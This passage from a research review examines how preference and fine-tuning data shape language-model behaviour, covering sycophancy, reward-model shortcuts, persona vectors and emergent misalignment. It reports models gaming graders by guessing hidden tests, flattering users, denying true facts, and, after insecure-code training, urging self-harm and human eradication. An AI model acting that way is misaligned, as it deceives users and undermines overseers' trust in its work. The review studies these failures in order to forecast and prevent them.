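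Perplexity might also have been a shortcut in the training data. The more likely response was the better one in 78 per cent of training examples for the extreme shifts and 67 per cent for the probing ones. If the models had learned this shortcut, they should have shared more mistakes with the perplexity rule after training on datasets where the rule worked well. The correlation between how well the rule worked on the training data and how many mistakes the models shared with it was only 0.2.

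Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining data are more salient to a model. For instance, a reward model may pick up the manner of a helpful or agreeable person because its pretraining data contains so much text written that way. This explanation can be tested independently, because perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, can be computed before fine-tuning. The researchers call their evidence for it weak. If it is right, reward models are likely to make errors on popular myths, because the pretraining data may contain the myth more often than the correction. Raters also tend to favour familiar text, so their labels could reinforce these errors.

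The researchers then collected 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had generalized poorly, including tests of popular misconceptions and sycophancy, and made them into a benchmark. They compared seven methods using a score called differential elicitation:

score = (accuracy after training − accuracy of the perplexity rule) / best accuracy with training on the test topic.

A perfect method would score about 48 per cent on average. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4 per cent, and the best method, Mass Mean Shift, scored 12 per cent. Mass Mean Shift takes the difference between the model's average activations for good and bad responses, then judges new responses by how far their activations lie in that direction. It was less accurate than fine-tuning on questions like those in the training set (86 against 94 per cent), so accuracy on familiar questions was a poor predictor of which method would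 generalize better. Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts, which means the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

A model's earlier preferences may be a weaker guide to its later ones when the new feedback covers the same kind of question as the test. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model. One had trained on three feedback datasets, and the other had also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each response had, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the reward. With HH-RLHF added, the estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A forecast based on the earlier version would have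 had the wrong sign for harmlessness.

By their figures, the two versions of the reward model preferred the same response in 66 per cent of pairs, while the later version agreed with the human label in 74 per cent, so the labels predicted the later version's preferences better than the earlier version did. The later version disagreed with the other 26 per cent of labels even though it was trained on them, but some of those labels may be mistakes. On the pairs where both versions disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34 per cent of the time.

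### Agreement with the user

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues used the HH-RLHF preference data to test whether raters reward agreement. They labelled the responses for a range of features and estimated how much each affected the raters' choices. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

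But sycophancy may begin before a model is trained on feedback. According to the same paper, a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues found it in pretrained models, while another researcher could not replicate the finding on OpenAI's pretrained models. This matters for forecasting because, in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, feedback has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses the user's false belief before that training. To measure how often a pretrained model endorses such beliefs, a forecaster needs only a set of questions and their correct answers.

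*Locating Sycophancy* also describes a more recent study of 11 models. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48 per cent of cases, they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Researchers can use this test without knowing which side is right, because a model that affirms both sides cannot be following a fixed judgment about the conflict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, recommends reversing the user's position in this way and measuring agreement separately from correctness, since a model can be polite without endorsing a false claim.

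In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, feedback favored agreement overall. The pressure toward agreement depended on how open the user seemed to correction and how the developers collected the ratings, so an average over a whole dataset could give a poor forecast for the cases that matter most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which preferred responses were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets.

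In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how training on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF changed the truthfulness of four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied either reinforcement learning with a reward model or direct preference optimization. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent (apparently relative to the starting accuracy). Agreement with biased statements about social groups rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent.

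Both changes came mostly from the first training step, in which the model imitates the preferred responses. This step does not use the rejected responses, so a forecaster who looked only at how preferred and rejected responses differed could have missed the changes. Li and colleagues later estimated which training examples had contributed to the changes, but they did not try to predict them.

The researchers suggest that the training made the models more sycophantic, but their tests of bias and ethics cannot distinguish this from a general tendency to say "yes". The bias score is the share of biased statements to which the model answers "yes". In the ethics test, the researchers asked whether various actions were against human morality, and the correct answer was always "yes". The models' average error rate on that test fell from 56.8 per cent to about 39 per cent, which the researchers count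 as an improvement. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would look more biased on the first test and more ethical on the second.

Shapira and colleagues come closest to a successful forecast for agreement. They found that reward tilt, their measure of how far a learned reward favours agreement over correctness, predicts the direction in which the model's behaviour drifts during further training. They tested this with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias to the data. Measuring the tilt requires a finished reward model, so the forecast comes after developers have collected the data and trained on it once, but before the reinforcement learning, which may be the more expensive stage.

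### Finding features in the data

A researcher who checks a dataset for agreement or length can find only those proxies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features without choosing them in advance. They mainly used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a long list of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns.

They start with two responses to the same prompt. An existing model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. The sparse autoencoder learns 32 patterns and approximates the difference as

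difference ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Each d is a pattern, itself a list of numbers, and each z is the amount of that pattern in this pair. Training makes the approximation as close as possible, but the network can use only about four patterns per pair on average and sets the other amounts to zero. Because of this limit, a pattern often corresponds to something people can name, such as the use of emojis. The network could otherwise spread every difference over all 32 patterns, and a single pattern would probably mean little to a person.

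To name a pattern, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which it is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. Another language model then applies this description to 300 other pairs. If its ratings don't match the amounts from the autoencoder, the researchers discard the feature. They then estimate how each remaining feature affects the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(α + β × amount of the feature + γ × difference in length).

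Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, and β is the effect of the feature after controlling for length. Only this last step needs human labels, so developers could find out which features a dataset can teach before they pay anyone to rate it. For instance, if the two responses in each pair never differ in how confident they sound, the ratings cannot teach a preference for confidence.

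Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features that raters rewarded or penalized:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12% |
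| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer without qualifications | +8% |
| PRISM | States definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |

Several of these preferences could conflict with truthfulness. Raters of HH-RLHF may have wanted direct answers where they were possible, but a model could learn from their choices to avoid expressing any uncertainty. Movva and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. Preferences also differ between datasets. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines datasets can't assume that a model will learn the preferences of any one of them.

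To see whether a model adopts such a feature, the researchers trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where raters disliked refusals even of harmful requests. The model chose correctly 8.9 per cent of the time on a safety test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples where the feature was strongest and trained the model again, it scored 46.2 per cent, with little change on other tests. Because they changed only those labels, this is good evidence that the examples had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers.

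A forecaster could have predicted this from the table, since the strongest feature in the data was one that the model learned. But other researchers had already reported that training on Chatbot Arena harms safety, so the study explains a known result rather than making a blind prediction. It also tested what a reward model learned, and a reward model does not write answers itself.

A more serious limit for truthfulness is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. Their features can therefore reveal proxies but can't show whether the data favors those proxies over truth. The measurement also doesn't involve the model that will be trained on the data, so it gives the same forecast for every model.

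A list of describable features can also miss part of what people prefer. The 32 features achieved 67 per cent of a reward model's improvement over guessing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap in 42 tasks, such as predicting which academic papers win prizes. It compared models trained on the full texts with models given only scores on criteria that people could state in words. The stated criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The data are votes, acceptances and awards, so the figures may differ for paid raters comparing chatbot answers.

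### False answers from true examples

Training data can teach a model to give false answers even when every answer in the data is true. The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, and released the training data. In about 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer correctly says that he didn't. Tülu 3 may wrongly reply that Benjamin Franklin didn't invent the lightning rod when a user asks when he did.

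Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced this mistake to the invention questions. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model may learn to recognize a chunk by an incidental feature, such as the form of its questions, and apply the behaviour wherever that feature appears. These examples show the model how to answer rather than rate its answers, but they pose the same problem as preference data. Both "reject this invention if it is false" and "reject any invention in a question of this form" fit the examples.

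The researchers built a search program called SURF to find such failures. A user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF uses a language model to write prompts that combine up to five randomly chosen attributes, such as formal vocabulary or a scientific subject. It sends the prompts to the model under test, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. In the next round, SURF is more likely to choose attributes that occurred in the worst failures. SURF usually tries about 360 prompts per round and needs only the model's answers, so researchers can also use it on commercial models.

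A second program, TURF, works back from a bad answer to the training data. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF identifies what is wrong with the bad answer and finds the 1,000 answer attributes in the data most similar to that flaw. It then counts the prompt attributes that occur with them. If one of the most common also appears in the prompt that led to the bad answer, it is probably the trigger. In one case, TURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unnecessary computer code in response to elaborate language. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses were in one set of coding examples.

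These counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues retrained models with different amounts of the invention data. Removing false inventions or adding real ones with correct answers made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false ones. Rejections of true facts also fell when the researchers removed the larger dataset that contained the invention questions. That dataset, of about 11,000 prompts, was meant to teach the model to push back against users and be less sycophantic, but it had also made the model more likely to reject true facts.

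The real inventions are separating examples, so this result agrees with the earlier experiments on evidence. A forecaster could have predicted the problem by counting the real inventions in the data, but thinking of this form of question would have been difficult. SURF can find such questions only by searching a model that has already been trained, and TURF needs a failure to start from.

Murray and colleagues also used SURF on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. The model wrongly contradicted the user in 9 per cent of the final search results for Opus 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-5.1, 52 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 85 per cent for Tülu 3. Because the search deliberately looked for failures, these figures don't measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. In one case, Haiku 4.5 replied that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.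 The researchers could not trace the commercial models' failures to their training data, which are private.

### Business training and honesty

Anthropic appears to have had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review by the blogger thezvi, the company trained that model on business techniques and on dealing with adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training made the model less honest and did not use it to train the next version, Opus 4.8.

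The results for the newer model fit this account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the company's tests of Opus 4.8, reports that honesty markedly improved in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks over many steps. It also reports that the model is somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. thezvi suspects that both changes came from removing the same training. The results don't prove this account, since Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may also differ in other ways. A clean test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the business data and one without.

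thezvi's account has Anthropic noticing the effect after training and mentions no earlier warning. The business data differ from human ratings, but they pose the same problem for a forecaster, who would have had to think of testing for honesty when the data were about something else.

Anthropic also reviewed the reasoning Opus 4.8 wrote during training. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company reports that in roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. This resembles the human simulator, which also bases its answers on what an evaluator will conclude. Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Developers can look for such reasoning during training, but only if the model writes it down.

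## Can a model's activations forecast what data will teach?

Forecasts based on the features that Movva and colleagues found in preference data are the same for every model trained on that data. To get a forecast for a particular model, researchers can run it over the data before fine-tuning and record its activations. They must then turn those activations into a prediction about behaviour, which is harder.

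### A direction for a trait

The best-known approach uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the original traits as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up).

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. For sycophancy, researchers ask the model a set of questions twice, once with a prompt that encourages sycophantic answers and once with a prompt that discourages them. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behaviour and whether it makes sense, and the researchers discard answers with low scores. They then average the activations at one layer over the words of the remaining answers:

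sycophancy direction v = average activation of sycophantic answers − average activation of non-sycophantic answers.

Researchers check the result by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes. If v affects behaviour, the answers become more sycophantic.

These directions appear very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Directions that worked for steering were present after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and they still worked on the finished assistant. The directions kept changing, though, and the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion words and word fragments, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The results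 were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

A forecaster can therefore look for a trait's direction in a pretrained model before any feedback, but the direction may be hard to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails for some traits, although researchers could get a direction from a related fine-tuned model instead. A forecaster working before fine-tuning may have no such model.

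### The projection difference

To find out how much of a trait a dataset contains, researchers project its activations onto the trait's direction. They compare the result with the projection of other answers to the same prompts:

projection difference = (average activation of training answers − average activation of comparison answers) · v / |v|.

The comparison answers could be the model's own, which would show how the training answers differ from what the model already writes. Subtracting the comparison answers' projection helps correct for the fact that some prompts produce a high projection whatever the answer.

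Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and let v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The activations for the training answers in dataset A average (4, 7), and those for the comparison answers average (2, 1). The difference is (2, 6), so the projection difference is (2 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 6. If the training answers in dataset B average (3, 2), the difference is (1, 1) and the projection difference is 1.4. A forecaster would expect dataset A to make the model more sycophantic than dataset B would. To predict how much more, she would need results from training the model on other datasets, because a projection difference of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of flattery.

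Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, report that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much the model then showed the corresponding trait. This movement can only be measured after fine-tuning, so it can't be used as a forecast. To flag suspicious datasets before training, Chen and colleagues proposed projecting the training data onto the persona vector.

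Datasets built to teach a trait are an easy test for such a method. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on such data raised the share of answers showing the trait from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Ordinary feedback data probably have much smaller effects, which a forecaster would have to tell apart.

### Detecting falsehood but not its effects

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried persona vectors on a harder problem. They fine-tuned models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The more wrong the training answers were, the more the model misbehaved on unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 to over 60 per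 cent.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers projected all 20 datasets onto eight trait directions in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Within each subject, the dishonesty projection rose with the level of wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80). But when they pooled the subjects and compared the projections with measured misalignment, the correlation for dishonesty was only 0.05. The subjects had different baselines, so a cooking dataset and a sports dataset with the same projection could have very different effects.

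Two other traits did better in the pooled comparison. The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The machiavellianism measure would have been useful to a forecaster who knew to choose it. But one of eight traits may look useful by chance, so the result needs to be tested on new datasets.

In another experiment, the researchers taught a model single false facts, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. To generate one training dataset, they told a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. To generate the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so both datasets contained only questions and answers. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts.

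Projections onto the persona vectors did not predict which false dataset would do more harm. Both datasets scored higher than matched true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. The projections did detect falsehood that two content filters missed. The filters, which used the text but not the model's activations, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of either dataset.

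The outcome depended on whether the model still represented the true fact after training. Among models trained on the asserted falsehoods, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of test questions. It can't be used for a forecast because it is taken after training, but the researchers also took a related measurement before training: how much probability the model gave to the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. In each of the four subjects, the less probability the model gave them, the more misaligned it later became, with a correlation above 0.8 on the same test questions. This measurement could not have distinguished between the two ways of teaching that Britain stayed in the European Union, because the probability the model gives that claim before training is the same for both.

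Raters also sometimes reward claims that a model represents as false. Training on those claims might affect more than the model's answers about lightning. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model to imitate only false answers, whereas most feedback is correct.

### Adding the data to the model

A persona vector can detect only a trait that someone has chosen. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, let the training data supply the direction. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, takes the model's activation at the end of each training example and averages over the dataset. It adds this average to the untrained model's activations while the model answers test questions:

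new activation = ordinary activation + α × average activation of the training data.

The number α controls how strongly the data affect the answers. If the answers change, the researchers forecast that fine-tuning will change them in the same way. They still have to choose the test questions, so they would miss any change that those questions don't reveal.

The researchers tested datasets that teach a preference without mentioning its object. Earlier studies had found that a model can pick up a liking for pandas, for instance, from examples that seem to have nothing to do with them. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data found nothing. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the object when the researchers asked for the model's favourite animal, leader or place:

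| Dataset | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method correctly forecast a rise, but it forecast 12.6 percentage points and the real rise was 89. It forecast almost the same rise for pandas, 12.4 points, where the real rise was 16.6. A developer using these forecasts to decide which dataset to worry about would have had no reason to choose the Reagan data.

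For New York, the forecast was for a rise, but the preference fell. The drop probably had little to do with this dataset, because fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also cut the preference, to 0.8 per cent, slightly below where the New York data left it. A forecast of behaviour has to include the changes that fine-tuning makes regardless of the data, and adding an average activation doesn't reproduce them.

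The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported what they call the best result. With an average over 32 examples from the Reagan data, the forecasts were:

| α | Forecast preference for Reagan (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no change to the model) | 9.4 |
| 1 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 |

The same data and model can therefore give a forecast that the preference will double or that it will fall by two thirds, depending on α. Wang and colleagues say that large values of α make the model produce repetitive nonsense, which accounts for the drop at 3, but also that the right value depends on the model and the task. A forecaster has to choose α before she knows the outcome. If "best" means closest to the outcome, the researchers chose α using the result they were trying to forecast, and when enough values are tried, even a poor method will often produce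 a forecast that comes close.

"Best" may instead mean the largest forecast rise. In tests of how often the model gave unsafe answers, the reported forecasts for two datasets used α = 2, although α = 1 came closer to the actual result for both. Choosing the largest rise doesn't require knowing the outcome, but it means the method can never forecast a fall, because α = 0 is among the options and leaves the rate unchanged. To test the method fairly, researchers would have to choose α using some datasets and then forecast the results for others.

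In the safety tests, the untrained model gave unsafe answers 40.75 per cent of the time, and the rate rose after training on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |

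The method correctly forecast a rise every time, but it forecast larger rises for the two instruction datasets than for the two code datasets, and the code datasets actually produced the larger rises. For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting the average activation also increased unsafe answers, to 46.0 per cent at α = −1 and 48.0 per cent at −2. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

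The method takes little compute. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. Averaging only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples was enough to forecast a rise. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to every example in the dataset carrying the bias, and say that mixed data would be harder. Feedback data are mixed, and if truth and the rater's opinion differ on 50 of 10,000 examples, those 50 get only 0.5 per cent of the weight in the average activation.

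### Which questions will change

Fine-tuning also changes a model's answers to some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how it would answer afterwards. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice or insecure code, then had other models score the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

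They summarized each question's activation by how strongly it pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear regression to predict the score. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 from guessing the average score every time. Activations from the original pretrained model did about as well as those from the assistant, so some of the information was present before fine-tuning.

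But the researchers fitted the regression to scores from the model they had already fine-tuned, so it predicts how that model will answer untested questions rather than forecasting the effects of training in advance. Developers might still do a pilot run, score a few hundred answers, and use the method to predict which other questions the model is likely to answer badly. This would work only if the pattern from the pilot also held after training on all the data, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

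They also compared the prompts in the training data with the test questions. The more a question's activation before fine-tuning overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation between questions in one version of the test, while overlap with random directions explained about 3 per cent. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 per cent. A forecaster could measure this overlap without training the model and use it to guess which questions the feedback will affect. She could not use it to predict whether the answers will become more or less truthful, since that depends on the training answers.

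### Preference data, seen through the model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, came closer to forecasting what a full preference dataset teaches. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers and planned to train it further, using direct preference optimization, on the comparisons in Dolci, an open dataset. First, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and grouped its features into clusters, each ideally corresponding to a concept such as refusing a request. Movva and colleagues had used a similar network on text embeddings, but here the features came from the model that would learn from the data.

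The researchers then looked for places in the dataset where raters favoured a concept unusually strongly:

signal = average (preferred − rejected) inside a group of examples − the same average outside it.

Suppose a feature for praising the user is more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, by an average of 0.30 in conversations about physics and 0.05 elsewhere. The signal is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The subtraction removes differences that occur across the whole dataset, such as those that arise because preferred answers are longer and so contain more of everything.

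The researchers grouped the examples in two ways. The global version grouped pairs whose answers covered similar material, and the local version grouped similar prompts. After training, the researchers had the model answer prompts from Dolci again, measured how much each cluster of features had changed, and compared this with the prediction. The global predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the changes and the local ones for 58 per cent. Many local groups contained only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so their effect on the model could easily be too small to see.

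These results are strong, but the test prompts came from the training dataset, and the prediction and the check used the same features. On such prompts, a model that had learned a proxy could match the prediction as well as one that had learned the intended concept.

Some predictions also held up on separate tests. The global version showed that preferred answers in Dolci often complied with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on standard safety tests after training. The local version identified prompts about speculative physics where the preferred answers were sycophantic, and after training the model more readily accepted the user's framing of such questions. However, its scores on general sycophancy tests were already high before this training and changed only slightly.

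### Changing what the model learns

If a forecast finds an unwanted concept, developers can try to stop the model learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They removed examples or words that carried the concept, steered the model during training, or added a prompt during training that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would attribute it to the prompt. They also subtracted a score for the concept from the reward:

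new reward = old reward − λ × concept score.

For example, suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1.5, and a plain answer has a reward of 1.6 and a flattery score of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the new rewards are 1.25 and 1.5, so training favours the plain answer.

Changing the reward worked relatively well for safety. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it usually made them refuse more harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones. Changing the reward and removing individual words and symbols both worked well for formatting, but the effects spread to other kinds of formatting. For example, targeting bold type also made the model use fewer tables or emojis. A linear probe trained to detect one kind of formatting seemed to detect elaborate formatting in general. Features from the sparse autoencoder affected the other kinds less, but they also removed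 less formatting overall.

Bhalla and colleagues had more trouble with behaviours tied to particular prompts. They tried to reduce questionable fan fiction, made-up links on sensitive topics, recognition of benchmark questions, and sycophancy about physics. All four fell on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. The researchers attribute this to their theory, which assumes that the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each concept, and that the concepts are statistically independent. Sycophancy about physics is related to politeness, helpfulness and sycophancy about other subjects, so the theory may not apply to it.

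### Can activations separate truth from its proxies?

In feedback data, truth and its proxies are closely correlated. To see what an average over the data can reveal, imagine a perfect instrument that reads off each property of the six answers in the first section's table:

| Property | Share of "good" answers | Share of "bad" answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
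| Most people believe it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Agrees with the rater | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

The instrument correctly gives agreement the highest score, but it gives truth and common belief the same score. In the larger dataset, where truth differed from the rater's opinion on 50 of 10,000 examples, agreement would score 1.00 and truth 0.99 if half the labels were "good". Real trait directions are much too noisy to reveal a difference of 0.01, so they would show a rise in both properties.

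Directions for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the directions for nervousness and carelessness. If that figure is the similarity between the directions, data that moved a model one unit along the first would appear to move it 0.6 units along the second. But steering a model to be more nervous changed its carelessness by only 18 per cent as much as its nervousness. A projection could therefore overestimate the side effect on behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that persona vectors may also be partly entangled with refusal.

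A forecaster can reduce these problems by measuring the projection difference only on separating examples, or by removing the part that the two directions share. Either step would show more clearly which property the labels favour, but the forecast also depends on how easily the model can extract each property. In the grammar experiments, models often kept using an easy proxy although some of the training data contradicted it, because the target was harder to extract. A projection difference measures how much of a trait the training answers contain, and no one has shown that it also reflects how readily the model will adopt that trait instead of a competing one.

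Lovering and colleagues propose making one feature easier to extract before fine-tuning. This would allow a test of whether activations can forecast what a model will learn. If the original and altered models learned different rules from the same mistaken labels, a useful forecasting method would have to predict that difference from their activations before fine-tuning.

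## Can a forecaster predict the outcome by reading the data?

Forecasting from activations requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to customers who fine-tune their models. Without that access, a person or a language model can try to forecast the outcome from the training data alone. Two large studies from 2026 tested how well such readers predict the effects of fine-tuning, and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines the related question of how training changes a model's broad values. Most of the tests involve emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data.

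### Narrow flaws with broad effects

In the original case of emergent misalignment, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to other questions between 26.8 and 34.5 per cent of the time. Even harmless data can have a small effect. *Position* (2026) reports rates of about 5 per cent after training on aesthetic or scatological preferences.

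The insecure-code data also fit more than one rule. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful matches the training examples just as well as one that behaves badly in general. Researchers still disagree about why models often learn something like general bad behaviour. The measured rate of bad answers also depends on the test questions, the judge model, and the threshold for calling an answer bad. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a forecaster has to say which behaviour she expects.

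### Five thousand yes-or-no questions

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced persona vectors.) For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase the rate of a failure mode such as sycophancy, deception or hallucination. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

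To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after on 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question has four options, one of which shows the failure. In one question about sycophancy, a user wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises his instinct. The answer to the forecasting question is "yes" only if the model chose bad options significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on accurate questions and answers.

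Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant gives business advice that enthusiastically accepts the user's flawed premises. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 classified as flawed but unlikely to be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six other datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 use real training data, most of them with flawed examples mixed in at rates of 10 to 50 per cent.

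The final test had 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the researchers had used to train a forecaster. The answer to 95 of the questions (22 per cent) was "yes".

### Scoring a forecast

The researchers used two main scores. The first is AUROC, which here measures how often a forecaster gives a "yes" question a higher number than a "no" question. The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

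Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The two scores measure different things, as an invented example with two forecasters shows:

| Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.20 |
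| No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.281 |

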